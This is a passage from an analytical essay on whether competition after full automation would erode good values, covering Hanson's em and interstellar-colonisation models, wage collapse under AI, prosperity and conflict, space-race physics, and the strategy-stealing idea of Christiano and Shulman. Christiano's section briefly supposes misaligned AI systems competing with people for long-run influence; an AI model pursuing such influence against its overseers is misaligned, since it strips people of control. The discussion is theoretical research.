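In these scenarios, the poor are minds that copy themselves or compete for wages, while people who own capital and don't make copies do very well. Hanson pointed out in a 1994 article that copying lowers wages but raises total wealth, so someone with diversified assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still grow richer. In *The Age of Em*, biological humans live comfortably on the margins of em society. Caplan complained in Econlib (2016) that Hanson frightened readers by describing humans as sidelined and without wages, when his scenario promised them immense prosperity.

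Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run a company that works on automating labour, make the same argument about AI in general in *Life after work*. They think full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but would probably still make most people vastly better off, because people also earn income from investments. Prices would matter too, since machines that do all the work would produce a much wider variety of goods.

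Wealth could protect good values in other ways. Prosperous people have so far chosen smaller families, so abundance would not necessarily produce a population large enough to consume it. Wealth also makes people's wants easier to satisfy. Someone with a thousand times a subsistence income could spend nine-tenths of it on art or strangers and still have a hundred times what she needs. If most owners were in that position, they could keep values that would have ruined a subsistence farmer. They might also see little reason to attack one another. *Growth and Civil War*, a 2023 paper by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that Assadi quotes, argues that prosperity raises the spoils of conflict but also makes people more content with what they have. It uses empirical evidence to argue that contentment grows quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal.

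Together these points describe a plausible future in which a stable number of wealthy people own loyal machines, want little more than they have and leave their neighbours alone. Each point depends on conditions that competition might change.

### Would the rich keep having few children?

Even when average fertility is low, a minority that wants more children can eventually become the majority. Suppose a group makes up a thousandth of the population, keeps its members, and doubles every 25 years, while everyone else's numbers stay level. It outnumbers everyone else after about 250 years. If its members were uploads that doubled every week, this would take about ten weeks.

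Hanson still expects something like the slower process. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he writes that today's civilisation will probably fall and give way to others, such as ones built by descendants of the Amish and the Haredim, religious groups with high birth rates. In a reply on Overcoming Bias to Alexander's essay on multipolar traps, he predicted that continued competition would lead our descendants to value reproduction directly and abstractly.

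Full automation would weaken this process among biological humans, however. In a farming society, a large family supplied more labour and could hold more land. When machines do all the work, an extra child earns nothing and must share the family's capital with the others, so nine heirs to a fortune control no more in total than one would. High birth rates would then change who makes up the population without changing which values guide the use of its resources, unless each person had an equal vote or received an equal public payment, which would again give larger groups more power. Trammell and Patel warned that a permanent cap on top incomes would have a similar effect.

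### Would people go on being satisfied?

The evidence that people stop wanting more is mixed. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* says that John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that his descendants would need to work only 15 hours a week, which has not quite happened. But long working hours don't prove that wants are endless. In a standard model that Hanson's 1994 article describes, people value both leisure and consumption. Rising wages give them a reason to work less because they are richer, but also a reason to work more because they lose more income by taking time off, so their hours barely change. The same model predicts much more leisure for people whose income doesn't depend on their own work, such as slave owners. Owners of AI systems would be in a similar economic position, so they might take the time off that Keynes expected.

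Assadi objects that the rate at which extra wealth loses its appeal depends on modern human psychology and could change. Hanson's article suggests that selection would favour values for which each additional unit of wealth matters about as much as the last, up to nearly the total wealth of the world. A lineage that stops accumulating when it has enough will hold a shrinking share of wealth compared with one that keeps accumulating. Hanson adds that such values would still favour caution in short-term gambles, because they would be roughly logarithmic in the returns to each gamble, as in the Kelly rule.

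Biological evolution would change human psychology slowly, and aligned AI might slow the change further. But the process doesn't have to start with new preferences, because some people already want as much wealth or influence as they can get.

### Does prosperity make conflict less attractive?

A simple model shows how much Garfinkel's argument depends on satiation. In it, two states have equal wealth, and a war would destroy a tenth of their combined wealth, leave the loser at bare subsistence and give the winner the rest. The table shows the chance of winning a state would need before it preferred war to peace. The first case assumes the state values each doubling of its wealth equally, and the second assumes it values each extra dollar equally.

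| Wealth of each state (subsistence = 1) | Each doubling equally valuable | Each dollar equally valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 63% |
| 100 | 89% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 56% |

As the first kind of state grows richer, it needs better odds of winning before it will fight, because it would lose almost everything it values if defeated and would less than double its wealth if victorious. A state that values every dollar equally becomes slightly more willing to fight as it grows richer. So if selection produced insatiable actors, growth would no longer make them more peaceful.

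Present-day evidence mostly supports Garfinkel on civil war. *Civil War*, a review of the field by Blattman and Miguel, reports that low income per head and slow growth are both robustly linked to civil war. Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2023), in *The ‘conflict trap’ reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, likewise find a strong correlation between growth and less armed conflict, but also note that conflict substantially reduces growth. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the damage war does to economies rather than any effect of wealth in reducing conflict.

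Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem in *War and Peace* by setting the economic prospects in an experiment. Players chose whether to accept the status quo or challenge a rival while their prospects declined, stayed constant or improved. They fought most often when their prospects were declining and least often when their prospects were improving. The researchers explain the differences with a model of psychological costs and reciprocity, which nonhuman decision-makers might lack.

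Wars between states may follow a different pattern. Boehmer and Sacko (2023), in *Economic Growth’s Catalyzing Effect on War*, argue that long periods of rapid growth can make leaders and the public too optimistic about using force, although trade and democratic neighbours reduce the danger. Both this argument and Garfinkel's could be right, since Garfinkel's is about levels of wealth rather than changes in confidence. If the world automated quickly, rapid growth would come before owners had time to get used to being rich.

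None of this evidence comes from societies thousands of times richer than today's. Even contented states may be caught in an arms race, because abundance makes military spending easier to bear but doesn't remove the reason for it. If two rivals both become ten times richer and one keeps spending the same fraction of its income on weapons, the other must also spend about ten times as much as before to keep up.

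### Workers who are not a population

The Malthusian argument applies to uploads because they have their own interests, keep their wages and decide whether to copy themselves. AI systems that serve their owners need not do any of these things. Hanson made this distinction in 1994. He compared having loyal human-level AI systems to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, and said the owner would have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure. He set that case aside because he assumed that uploads would come first. In *The Age of Em* he still assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when uploads arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so the case he set aside now looks more relevant.

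If aligned AI workers have no wages and no claim to public support, copying them doesn't divide anyone's income. A firm could start another million software agents without bankrupting a guaranteed income program for humans. The workers could multiply until the last one barely covered its running costs, as in Hanson's account, but the surplus from all the others would go to their owners and to the owners of scarce inputs.

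Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how this would affect people who depend on wages. He writes output as

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1,

where L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AI that can do every job adds to L, and investment adds to K, but nobody can invest in more land. Suppose c is 0.1, technology stands still, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. Output then grows about 500-fold, so the wage halves. Landowners receive a tenth of output in this model, so their income grows about 500-fold.

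Better technology could outweigh this effect for many years, and Barnett thinks wages might rise for a while after such AI arrives. But he expects innovation to reach physical limits eventually, after which land, energy and other resources that investment cannot increase would hold wages down. With only human workers, wages cannot stay below what humans need to survive, but once AI can replace those workers, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI system, which may be much lower. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

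A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task for which they give up less other output than machines would. Barnett accepts this but points out that it guarantees only that trade will benefit both sides, not that wages will buy enough food. AI might make food more expensive if owners of computing hardware outbid farmers for land. People without capital would therefore share in the abundance only through public support, charity or some distribution of assets, and this support would have to keep up with the price of land and energy.

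Whether the workers count as a population is also a moral question. *Superintelligence 18* says AI workers might deserve moral consideration, and that their welfare could then matter more than that of the relatively few humans. It adds that they might be much like slaves, perhaps selected to like their condition. Denying them any claim to income would protect human incomes, but it would not make the workers' lives good if they were conscious.

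### What satisfied owners could still lose

Abundance helps most with goals that cost a fixed amount. Suppose one owner has $1 billion, earns 10% a year, spends $10 million a year and has her AI systems reinvest the rest. A rival starts with the same wealth and earns the same return, but spends nothing. Her share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 47% and then levels off. An owner who wants a comfortable life, a family and a protected forest could have all three and remain almost as rich as someone who wants only to expand.

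Her position would be worse if her wants grew with her income, or if she stopped accumulating once she had enough. This could matter quickly, because Hanson thinks the age of em might last only a year or two by ordinary clocks. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 17-million-fold in two years. Suppose an owner spent a tenth of her income throughout, while a rival who started with equal wealth reinvested everything. Her share of their combined wealth would fall from half to about 16%, though she would still be far richer than when she began. Hanson tells people who don't want to become highly copied uploads to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

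That lineage might not stay comfortable either. Hanson says in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while". According to *The Age of Em*, instability in em civilisation would limit how long slow-running retired ems could expect to live, and biological humans would face the same risk. Loyal AI workers would not revolt, but other owners could still use them to seize property.

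Being rich also offers little reassurance to someone whose aims have no natural limit. A person who wants to relieve suffering wherever it occurs, or to create as many good lives as possible, never has enough, and every resource that goes to someone else is a loss by her standards. The problem is worst for resources that nobody owns yet, because others can claim them while she spends her income on doing good now.

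## Would a race for space consume the resources it is run for?

Nearly all the resources that nobody owns yet are in space. The Sun holds 99.8% of the Solar System's mass, as the essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* notes, and our galaxy contains at least a hundred billion other stars. If rival groups raced to settle them, they might burn much of what they found to reach the next site first. The sites might also go to whoever cared least about anything except reaching them. Hanson's 1998 paper on the cosmic commons describes both effects, and later writers have questioned how large each would be.

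### How the frontier selects its settlers

Hanson pictures space as almost empty apart from "oases", such as stars. A seed is a craft that carries whatever it needs to turn an oasis's raw materials into a working economy. It lands and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds towards oases further out. Seeds at the front fly at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, and whoever lands first keeps it. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that a seed which finds its target occupied is too weak to try another.

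Each colony chooses how long to stay, how far to send its seeds, how fast they fly and how sturdily to build them. The model describes these choices with a few symbols:

- x is the distance a seed flies from one oasis to the next.
- T is the time from one landing to the next, including both the stay and the flight.
- v is the seed's speed, so the flight takes x/v and the stay lasts T − x/v.
- h is the seed's hardiness, its ability to survive collisions and breakdowns.
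- R(T − x/v) is what a colony can spend on seeds after a stay of that length, once it has paid for its launching equipment.
- C is the cost of one more seed, which depends on v and h.
- A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the flight. It depends on x, v and h.

A colony can therefore build R/C seeds, of which one in every A survives. The expected number of successors is

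G = R(T − x/v) / (C·A).

At the very front, every oasis ahead is empty, so each surviving seed founds a colony. The settlers who stay at the front are those who choose x, T, v and h to maximize x/T, their average speed of advance including stops, while keeping G at least 1. This condition means that each colony leaves at least one successor on average.

Suppose that one group's colonies stay 30 years, save enough to build 1,000 seeds, and send them 10 light-years at half the speed of light. If one seed in 1,000 survives, G is 1, and the group advances 10 light-years every 50 years. A second group does the same, except that its colonies stay 40 years and build 2,000 seeds. Its G is 2, but it takes 60 years to advance 10 light-years. After 3,000 years, the first group is 600 light-years from home and the second is 500. The second group may have far more colonies, but none of them is at the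 front, where settlers can choose freely among the oases.

The second group could have used its surplus seeds to go faster, by leaving sooner or aiming further. If even a few of its colonies do this and don't die out, their descendants pull ahead of the rest. The same thing happens at any front where G is above 1, so after enough generations the leading settlers are those who have turned all their surplus into speed, whether or not they planned to. A colony at the front that spends part of its income on parks or scholarship has a smaller R, which pushes its G below 1 unless it stays longer, and if it stays longer it falls behind.

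### What the winners do, and what they leave

At a stable front, therefore, an average of only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found another colony, even if the colony there grows enormously and launches a trillion seeds.

With losses on that scale, hardiness is very valuable. If a seed runs the same risk of destruction in every light-year, A rises exponentially with distance. A seed that can penetrate twice as far faces half the risk per light-year, which halves the exponent and reduces A to its square root. Suppose a colony would have to launch a trillion plain seeds for one to arrive. The average plain seed gets less than 4% of the way. With seeds that penetrate twice as far, the colony needs only a million, so it would spend up to a million times the resources on each one. If the seeds' range doubled again, a thousand would be enough.

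Hanson also derives how patient the settlers are. They will wait indefinitely for an investment whose returns keep pace with the advancing wave, and they discount returns that fall behind it. If the risk per light-year is constant, they don't launch until growth at their oasis has begun to slow. He infers that if our descendants had such preferences from the start, they would stay in the Solar System until economic growth stopped accelerating.

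Most settlers eventually fall behind the front through bad luck. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry after it instead of stopping to build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Few people would remain behind the front, and any resources that could have supported rapid growth would be gone.

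Most resources might survive the race, however, because collecting a star's light or extracting its mass might take too long to interest settlers in a hurry. Hanson used this to explain how a wave of aliens could have passed through our part of the galaxy and left it looking untouched. One survey he cites found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of the light from each of 230 nearby sunlike stars. He didn't estimate what fraction of the resources at each settled site the race would destroy. A sunlike star shines for about ten billion years, so a colony that captured all its light for a thousand years and then left would have used a ten-millionth of the star's lifetime output.

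Slower settlers could come later and use what the first wave ignored. Hanson didn't model this possibility, and he called the omission perhaps the most serious in the paper. He calculated that a second wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would have covered less than half as much space, since volume grows with the cube of distance. The resources behind the first wave might therefore sit idle for a very long time without being lost.

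### Life on the frontier

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described how people might live near such a front a million years from now. They would spend little on luxuries that didn't help a colony grow or a seed travel, and would ignore what happened to an oasis after the seeds had left. Hanson compares their lives to those of most wild animals and most subsistence farmers, and adds that they could still find value, nobility and happiness in such lives. After such a long contest, nearly all of them would use the same strategy, though they might care a great deal about tiny differences in it.

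Settlers at the frontier would accept large risks to any one seed, because losses average out over a wide front. Settlers who had fallen behind would seek out risk, preferring a chance of going much faster or much slower to a guaranteed middling speed. The contest might also favour close local cooperation. Hanson imagines "threads" of allied colonies along a path, which keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Competition would favour loyalty and restraint between allies wherever these helped the group to advance.

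The 2008 chapter also revises the picture of an empty region behind the wave. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists behind at oases far from the front. If these colonists drop out of the race and develop a few scattered oases, their seeds can soon resettle the area. Invading even a moderately developed oasis would use more resources than the oasis is worth, so they could hold it indefinitely. The region would then be "lively and full".

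This matters for values because most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the front. Everyone there would descend from frontier lineages, but the race would have little influence on what they do once they stop racing. Hanson says that competition selects only weakly against leaving such colonists behind, so their behaviour could be somewhat arbitrary. Some might hold values that would have ruined a frontier colony. Others might keep expanding wherever they could, and he leaves open how local competition would later affect them.

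### The period in which coordination is still possible

None of this follows if the settlers remain under common control. Hanson imagines a strong, stable government that ensures for a million years that every colonist has nearly the same personality. If all the colonists wanted to expand slowly, expansion would be slow.

The crucial period for such coordination begins when groups can first compete to settle other stars. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, a group that breaks the rules gains little by leaving early, because richer and more advanced pursuers can overtake it. As growth at the centre slows, the pursuers lose this advantage. A fast-moving settler can dodge weapons fired from a great distance. Threats and rewards from home also arrive too late to change what happens at the front, so once enough settlers with different aims have gone far enough,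 nobody can call them back.

Slower growth therefore both starts the race and removes the means of stopping it. In the 1998 model, settlers with frontier preferences have no reason to leave until growth slows, and that is also when reprisals stop working.

Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Besides the limits on technology and coordination, he assumes that interstellar travel is neither too easy nor too hard, that colonists gain little by developing neighbouring oases together, and that their behaviour is stable enough across generations for selection to act on it. Later work has most directly challenged his assumption about the length of each journey. In his model, seeds fail more often the further they travel, so the quickest way to cross a great distance is to stop often.

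### Fewer, longer journeys

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) starts instead from Sandberg's earlier work with Stuart Armstrong, which outlined how a civilisation could use a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would then build others and send them to the stars around it. Settlers would cover the same space in a few generations, so evolutionary pressure would have little time to act.

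Suppose a habit lets a lineage gain 0.1% on the others each generation, and each hop takes one generation. If the lineage crosses our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, in hops of 10 light-years, the journey takes 10,000 generations and its numbers rise about 22,000-fold relative to the others. If it crosses in two hops, they rise by only 0.2%.

Probes travelling between galaxies benefit from a few more stops, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the matter around it. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light can get 86% further if it stops to accelerate again every billion years. Stopping more often adds almost no distance. So even on the largest scale, a lineage might go through only a handful of generations.

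Long journeys also depend on probes surviving them, and there is less evidence about whether they would. Near the speed of light, even a grain of dust could destroy a probe. By Sandberg's formula, a one-kilogram probe hitting a 2.5-microgram grain would have to be traveling below about 63% of the speed of light to avoid the risk of complete destruction, while a hundred-kilogram probe could exceed 99.9%. He notes that estimates of the number of large grains between the stars are uncertain. A few heavy probes will be enough if the risks are low, but if the risks are too high, even vast numbers may fail, and settlers would have to make shorter hops, as Hanson assumed.

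### What a little more speed costs

A race could still waste a great deal in one generation if each group kept spending more on speed to beat the others. According to relativity, the energy needed to bring a mass m to speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, so no finite amount of energy is enough to reach the speed of light.

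The probe also has to stop. Sandberg gives the launch mass for a probe that brakes with a perfect rocket, one that turns all its fuel into light. Together, his two formulas imply that a civilisation must use up 1/(1 − v/c) kilograms of mass for each kilogram of payload, counting both fuel and launch energy. The table shows what using this mass achieves on a journey of 100,000 light-years.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Mass used per kg of payload | Journey time |
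|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 kg | 200,000 years |
| 90% | 10 kg | 111,111 years |
| 99% | 100 kg | 101,010 years |
| 99.9% | 1,000 kg | 100,100 years |
| 99.99% | 10,000 kg | 100,010 years |

Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes ten times the resources and saves 910 years. Another tenfold increase saves only 90. A group that wants to win no matter how much it uses up might still do it, since arriving a day before anyone else is enough to claim an empty star.

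But the total resources used could still be small. Sending a 500-tonne payload to each of a hundred billion stars at 99.99% of the speed of light would use less than a billionth of the Sun's mass. Even if 999 in every thousand probes were lost and the senders launched enough to replace them, they would use less than a millionth. Worse engines would need far more mass. A fusion rocket of the kind Sandberg considers would need about 100 kilograms at launch for each kilogram of payload to brake from half the speed of light, and about five billion kilograms to brake from 99%. Racers with only such engines would fly more slowly, unless they found another way to brake.

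Sandberg concludes that the resources used for speed are very small compared with the space that fast probes can reach. He also says a civilisation could get up to 10^30 times as much use out of its energy by saving it until the universe is much colder. He warns that early conflict, or any incentive to use resources before rivals do, might therefore destroy far more value than the launches do. He thinks bad ground rules, or none, could still lead to major waste because distant settlements cannot enforce rules on one another.

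### Racing with numbers

Once probes reach the highest speed that engineering allows, groups can no longer compete by making them faster. Sandberg notes that they might instead launch more and more probes at the same target, like lottery tickets, and that this could use up any amount of resources. In a 2026 online exchange started by the computer engineer Wei Dai, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, the participants mainly disagree about whether rivals would do this.

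Dai wrote that, since reading Hanson's 1998 paper, he had seen space settlement as close to a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this outcome was possible but unlikely. He tentatively believed that a civilisation could send a huge number of probes at nearly the maximum speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more resources wouldn't help. He also expected negotiation to be fairly easy, because he thought strongly locust-like values were unlikely.

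Dai replied with a passage written by a language model, which he said matched his own understanding. According to the passage, the energy needed to go faster rises so steeply near the speed of light that racers must convert almost all the mass they can find into propulsion. A third participant objected that this wasn't nearly quantitative enough, since adding a few more nines to a speed expressed as a decimal fraction of light speed brings no meaningful advantage. The table above supports the objection, because the steep rise in energy is also a reason to stop seeking more speed. Dai accepted that the passage was inconclusive and suggested instead that groups could gain by sending more colony ships and more warships to escort them.

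He illustrated this with a simple game. Players A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns an amount c of what it owns, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to what they burn. Player A ends up with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

If B burns very little, A can take almost all of the second galaxy by burning many times as much, which is still a small amount, and the same is true for B. The only stable outcome is for each to burn 0.25, half of what it owns. They then divide the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, although each would have had 1 if neither had burned anything.

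More players make the result worse. If ten players each start with a tenth of the first galaxy, each uses up nine-tenths of its holding, so together they destroy 90% of one galaxy to acquire another. But the waste depends heavily on how much extra spending raises a player's share. In Dai's two-player game, a player who doubles its spending while the other's stays fixed raises its share from a half to two-thirds. If doubling raised the share only to about 52%, each player would use up 5% of its holding. Greenblatt in effect argues that the real contest is closer to this second case. The physics of speed supports him on launches, but nobody in the exchange had figures for fighting over a site once two fleets have arrived.

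The third participant argued that most of the reachable mass lies between the starting point and the far edge, and that by the time settlers have stopped and begun to harvest it, the front has moved on, so they cannot use it to win the race. Dai answered that this assumes either very long direct flights or slow harvesting. If probes can travel only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and settlers can quickly convert a star's mass into energy, each new colony will find more targets worth burning its star for.

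War might waste more resources than settlement. In a 2022 blog post, reproduced in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson considered alien civilisations whose borders meet. Tiny seeds can travel fast because they grow after landing, but an army's supplies don't multiply on the way. Moving them at more than about 2% of light speed might take a ruinous amount of energy, unless the receivers could recover it. If moving them took few resources and defence had little advantage, each side might draw on its whole territory to stock the border against a rival it had not yet seen, and two equally prepared sides could waste most of what they had.

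If defenders had a strong advantage, there would be less reason to fight. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* offers the guess that a settled star could hold off an equally powerful attacker with a fifth of its energy, or perhaps a twentieth. An attacker 100 light-years away sees the target as it was a century ago, and must wait another century after striking to learn whether the strike worked. But each star would still need constant surveillance and a protective cloud of debris, and the stars' owners could avoid this ongoing use of resources only if they trusted one another.

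### Waste, and a change of owners

In Dai's game the players are identical, so the race doesn't favour anyone's values. It destroys half a galaxy, and both players would gain from an agreement to divide the prize without burning anything. Much of the loss in Hanson's model is of the same kind. Settlers launch seeds at oases that rivals have already reached, and strip colonies only because a rival would otherwise get ahead. Any settlers who would have preferred a slower advance share these losses.

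When fast settlers replace slow ones at the front, resources pass from the slow to the fast, whether or not any are wasted. The faster seed would arrive first even if launches used almost no resources. And if the fast settlers are locusts, they lose nothing they value by stripping an oasis to launch more seeds.

In Sandberg's model, one group can take almost everything from another with little waste. Two groups begin at the same time and place, with the same technology and full knowledge of each other's plans. The richer group sends a probe of the same mass to every target its rival has chosen, and uses its extra resources to make each probe slightly faster. It reaches every target first, even if it started with only 51% of the resources. The poorer group can do better by surprising its rival, by concentrating on a few targets, or by gambling once both sides have reached the speed limit.

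Here one contest at the start decides which existing values spread, whereas in Hanson's account the frontier reshapes the settlers over thousands of generations. The outcome of that contest depends on how much each group owns when the launches begin. A rich group with good values could win without becoming more like a locust, provided it was willing to race first and use its gains later, but a group that had already become poorer than its rivals on Earth might get nothing.

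The decisive contest could come even earlier. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever controls the Sun's energy could launch the best probes and stop others from launching theirs. Machines could use sunlight to build more solar collectors from asteroids, and the collectors would power more machines, so a small lead would grow quickly. In the author's model, a rival who starts four years late needs about 80 times the leader's original investment to catch up. The author's rough guess is that contests on Earth and around the Sun, rather than the race between the stars, will settle almost everything about humanity's long-term course. In that case, several independent groups would race for the galaxy only if no group had won either earlier contest.

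Launching first isn't always an advantage. Sandberg works through a case in which one group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it flew directly, but it can arrive in 214 by first settling nearby stars and then pooling their resources for a final dash. It wins only if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

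A cautious group may have to give up such early gains. Greenblatt, in a separate comment, worried that a race to launch probes could put people who want to reflect for longer at a disadvantage. Sandberg's condition for a worthwhile delay gives a way to measure that disadvantage. A group that launches d years after its rival still arrives first if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

where L is the distance in light-years, v₁ is the rival's speed and v₂ is its own, both as fractions of the speed of light.

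Suppose the group wants a thousand years to decide what to do with the stars. If its target is a billion light-years away and the rival flies at 99.9% of the speed of light, the group can make up the time by flying at slightly over 99.9001%, which takes about 0.1% more resources per probe. If the target is on the far side of our galaxy and the rival flies at 90%, the group needs 90.8%, which takes about 9% more. But if the rival crosses the galaxy at 99.9%, it arrives only 100 years after a beam of light that left with it, so no probe launched a thousand years later can overtake it. The group also can't catch up at any distance if the rival is already flying as fast as engineering allows. In that case, if the group waited even a year, it would lose every star that both of them wanted.

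## Can good values copy the winning strategy and wait?

A group that stops to reflect before launching space probes may lose the stars to faster rivals, but it could launch at once and reflect after the probes arrive. More generally, as Shulman proposed, actors with good values could copy whatever their most ruthless rivals do to gain resources, and use those resources later.

### Stealing a strategy

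The idea takes its name from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the players take turns, both can make the same moves, and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could open anywhere, then act as though she were second and follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof shows that a player who can do everything her opponent can, and has an extra move, is at no disadvantage, but it doesn't show her how to play well.

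In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applies the idea to rivalry between people and AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. He assumes that whatever such a system might do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. This influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it. The same reasoning applies when the rivals are other people with their own aligned AI systems.

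Suppose people with good values own 99% of the world's resources and a locust owns 1%. The people with good values could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the locust, and each group could copy whatever the locust does. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the locust on average, so together they should keep 99%. They might do even better by cooperating.

Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible starting point and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that alignment might be too hard, leaving people unable to use AI as effectively as their rivals, but reliably aligned AI removes that problem. Another is that a rival with nothing as fragile as a human body to lose might threaten to kill people. A third is that people want things besides influence over the distant future. In the comments, Christiano added that some owners might hand their resources to an AI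 system that seemed a good idea at the time.

The example of the 99 groups also depends on a fixed prize, so that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Dai thinks real contests are rarely like this, and he illustrates the difference with a game that at most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values winning at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. B values a victory for A at 0, but A is more generous and values a victory for B at 2. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If she passes, B gets the same options, except that the button now gives him the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

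B would press the button, because a 60% chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and a 50% chance is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 1.2 to her. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders. She could copy B's recklessness, but by her own standards she would do worse than if she surrendered. Greenblatt answered that once alignment is solved, the prize is close to fixed for people who care mainly about the long run, because they want a share of a given stock of resources. He allowed a few exceptions, such as weapons that could destroy the whole stock.

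Dai had raised a different difficulty in a 2019 comment on Christiano's post. Somebody has to understand a complicated strategy to copy it, and an AI system that defers to its owner's short-term wishes would inherit her mistakes. Christiano replied that he had in mind an owner who tells her system to acquire influence she can use later for whatever she turns out to want, rather than one who tells it to start a car company because cars are profitable. She wouldn't need to understand the plan herself, but she would still need to ask for the right thing.

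### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

In a 2012 blog post, Shulman had already tested the idea on the race for space. He imagined two advanced civilisations, close together, that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into places where many people lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible, and create much less happiness, or even misery. If the Locusts were certain to take nearly everything, very little of the future's value could survive. But an even split without waste would be half as good as a universe settled entirely by the Eudaimonians.

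Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at close to top speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then use their resources to create good lives.

This plan requires each probe to carry instructions for what to do after the race. A probe already needs an AI system, star maps and a vast library of technology, which might fill many exabytes. Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion, or one gigabyte per exabyte, which is enough for the text of about a thousand long books. The instructions could also be much shorter, with just a command to obey orders that will follow behind the frontier.

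Most of a probe's mass would be engines, fuel, shielding and manufacturing equipment, with only a small part for data. Shulman therefore puts the loss of speed at perhaps a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99, and at nearly the speed of light they would arrive less than four days late. Collisions and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference. These fractions are illustrative and not derived from a probe design, so it helps to know how large a slowdown would matter.

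Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, each keeps every star it reaches first, and the Eudaimonians expand more slowly by a small fraction e. The Locusts eventually surround them, leaving them a sphere about 10/e light-years across. A 1% slowdown would confine the Eudaimonians to a sphere about 1,000 light-years across, a tiny part of our galaxy. If the slowdown were one billionth, the sphere would be about 10 billion light-years across, and if it were one trillionth, the sphere would be about 10 trillion light-years across.

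Any slowdown would therefore be ruinous in a race that went on forever, as Shulman accepts. But the universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years. That region is far smaller than a sphere 10 trillion light-years across, so the race would end while the border between the civilisations was still almost flat, with about half of the galaxies on each side. Civilisations that started further apart could tolerate a larger slowdown. If they began in neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, even a slowdown of one part in 4,000 would leave the slower one a sphere 10 billion light-years across.

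The Eudaimonians' values also have to survive the journey. Living things introduce errors when they reproduce, but computers can compare several copies of the same data and repair the ones that differ. If each copy of an instruction has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption, and the errors are independent, a majority vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion with three copies and about once in 10^17 with five. This protects well against random damage, but not against the changes Bostrom feared in minds that learn and acquire new abilities.

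To keep up with the Locusts, the Eudaimonians would have to copy some of their waste. Shulman imagines settlers dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up with the frontier, or taking apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that help the leaders go a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would join in as long as such projects brought in more resources than they used up. As the accessible universe filled, there would be less to gain by going faster, so the Eudaimonians could cut back well before the end and would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached.

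Carlsmith is less sure that the waste would stay tolerable. He imagines Locusts that burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Eudaimonians would then have to burn whole galaxies too, leaving nothing of them, or lose almost everything by the geometry above. But this assumes that burning more fuel can still get a probe there 1% sooner, which is impossible if it already flies at more than 99% of the speed of light.

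Sandberg's formulas for perfect rockets give a rough idea of how much mass it would take to keep any rival from being much faster. A probe at 99.9999999% of the speed of light is at most a billionth slower than any other probe, and it uses about a billion kilograms of mass for each kilogram of payload. Sending 500 tonnes at that speed to each of a hundred billion stars would use about eight times the mass of the Earth. Dust and weaker engines would probably force everyone to fly more slowly, but this would not harm the Eudaimonians because the Locusts would be slowed too.

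### Who would wait, and who would pay?

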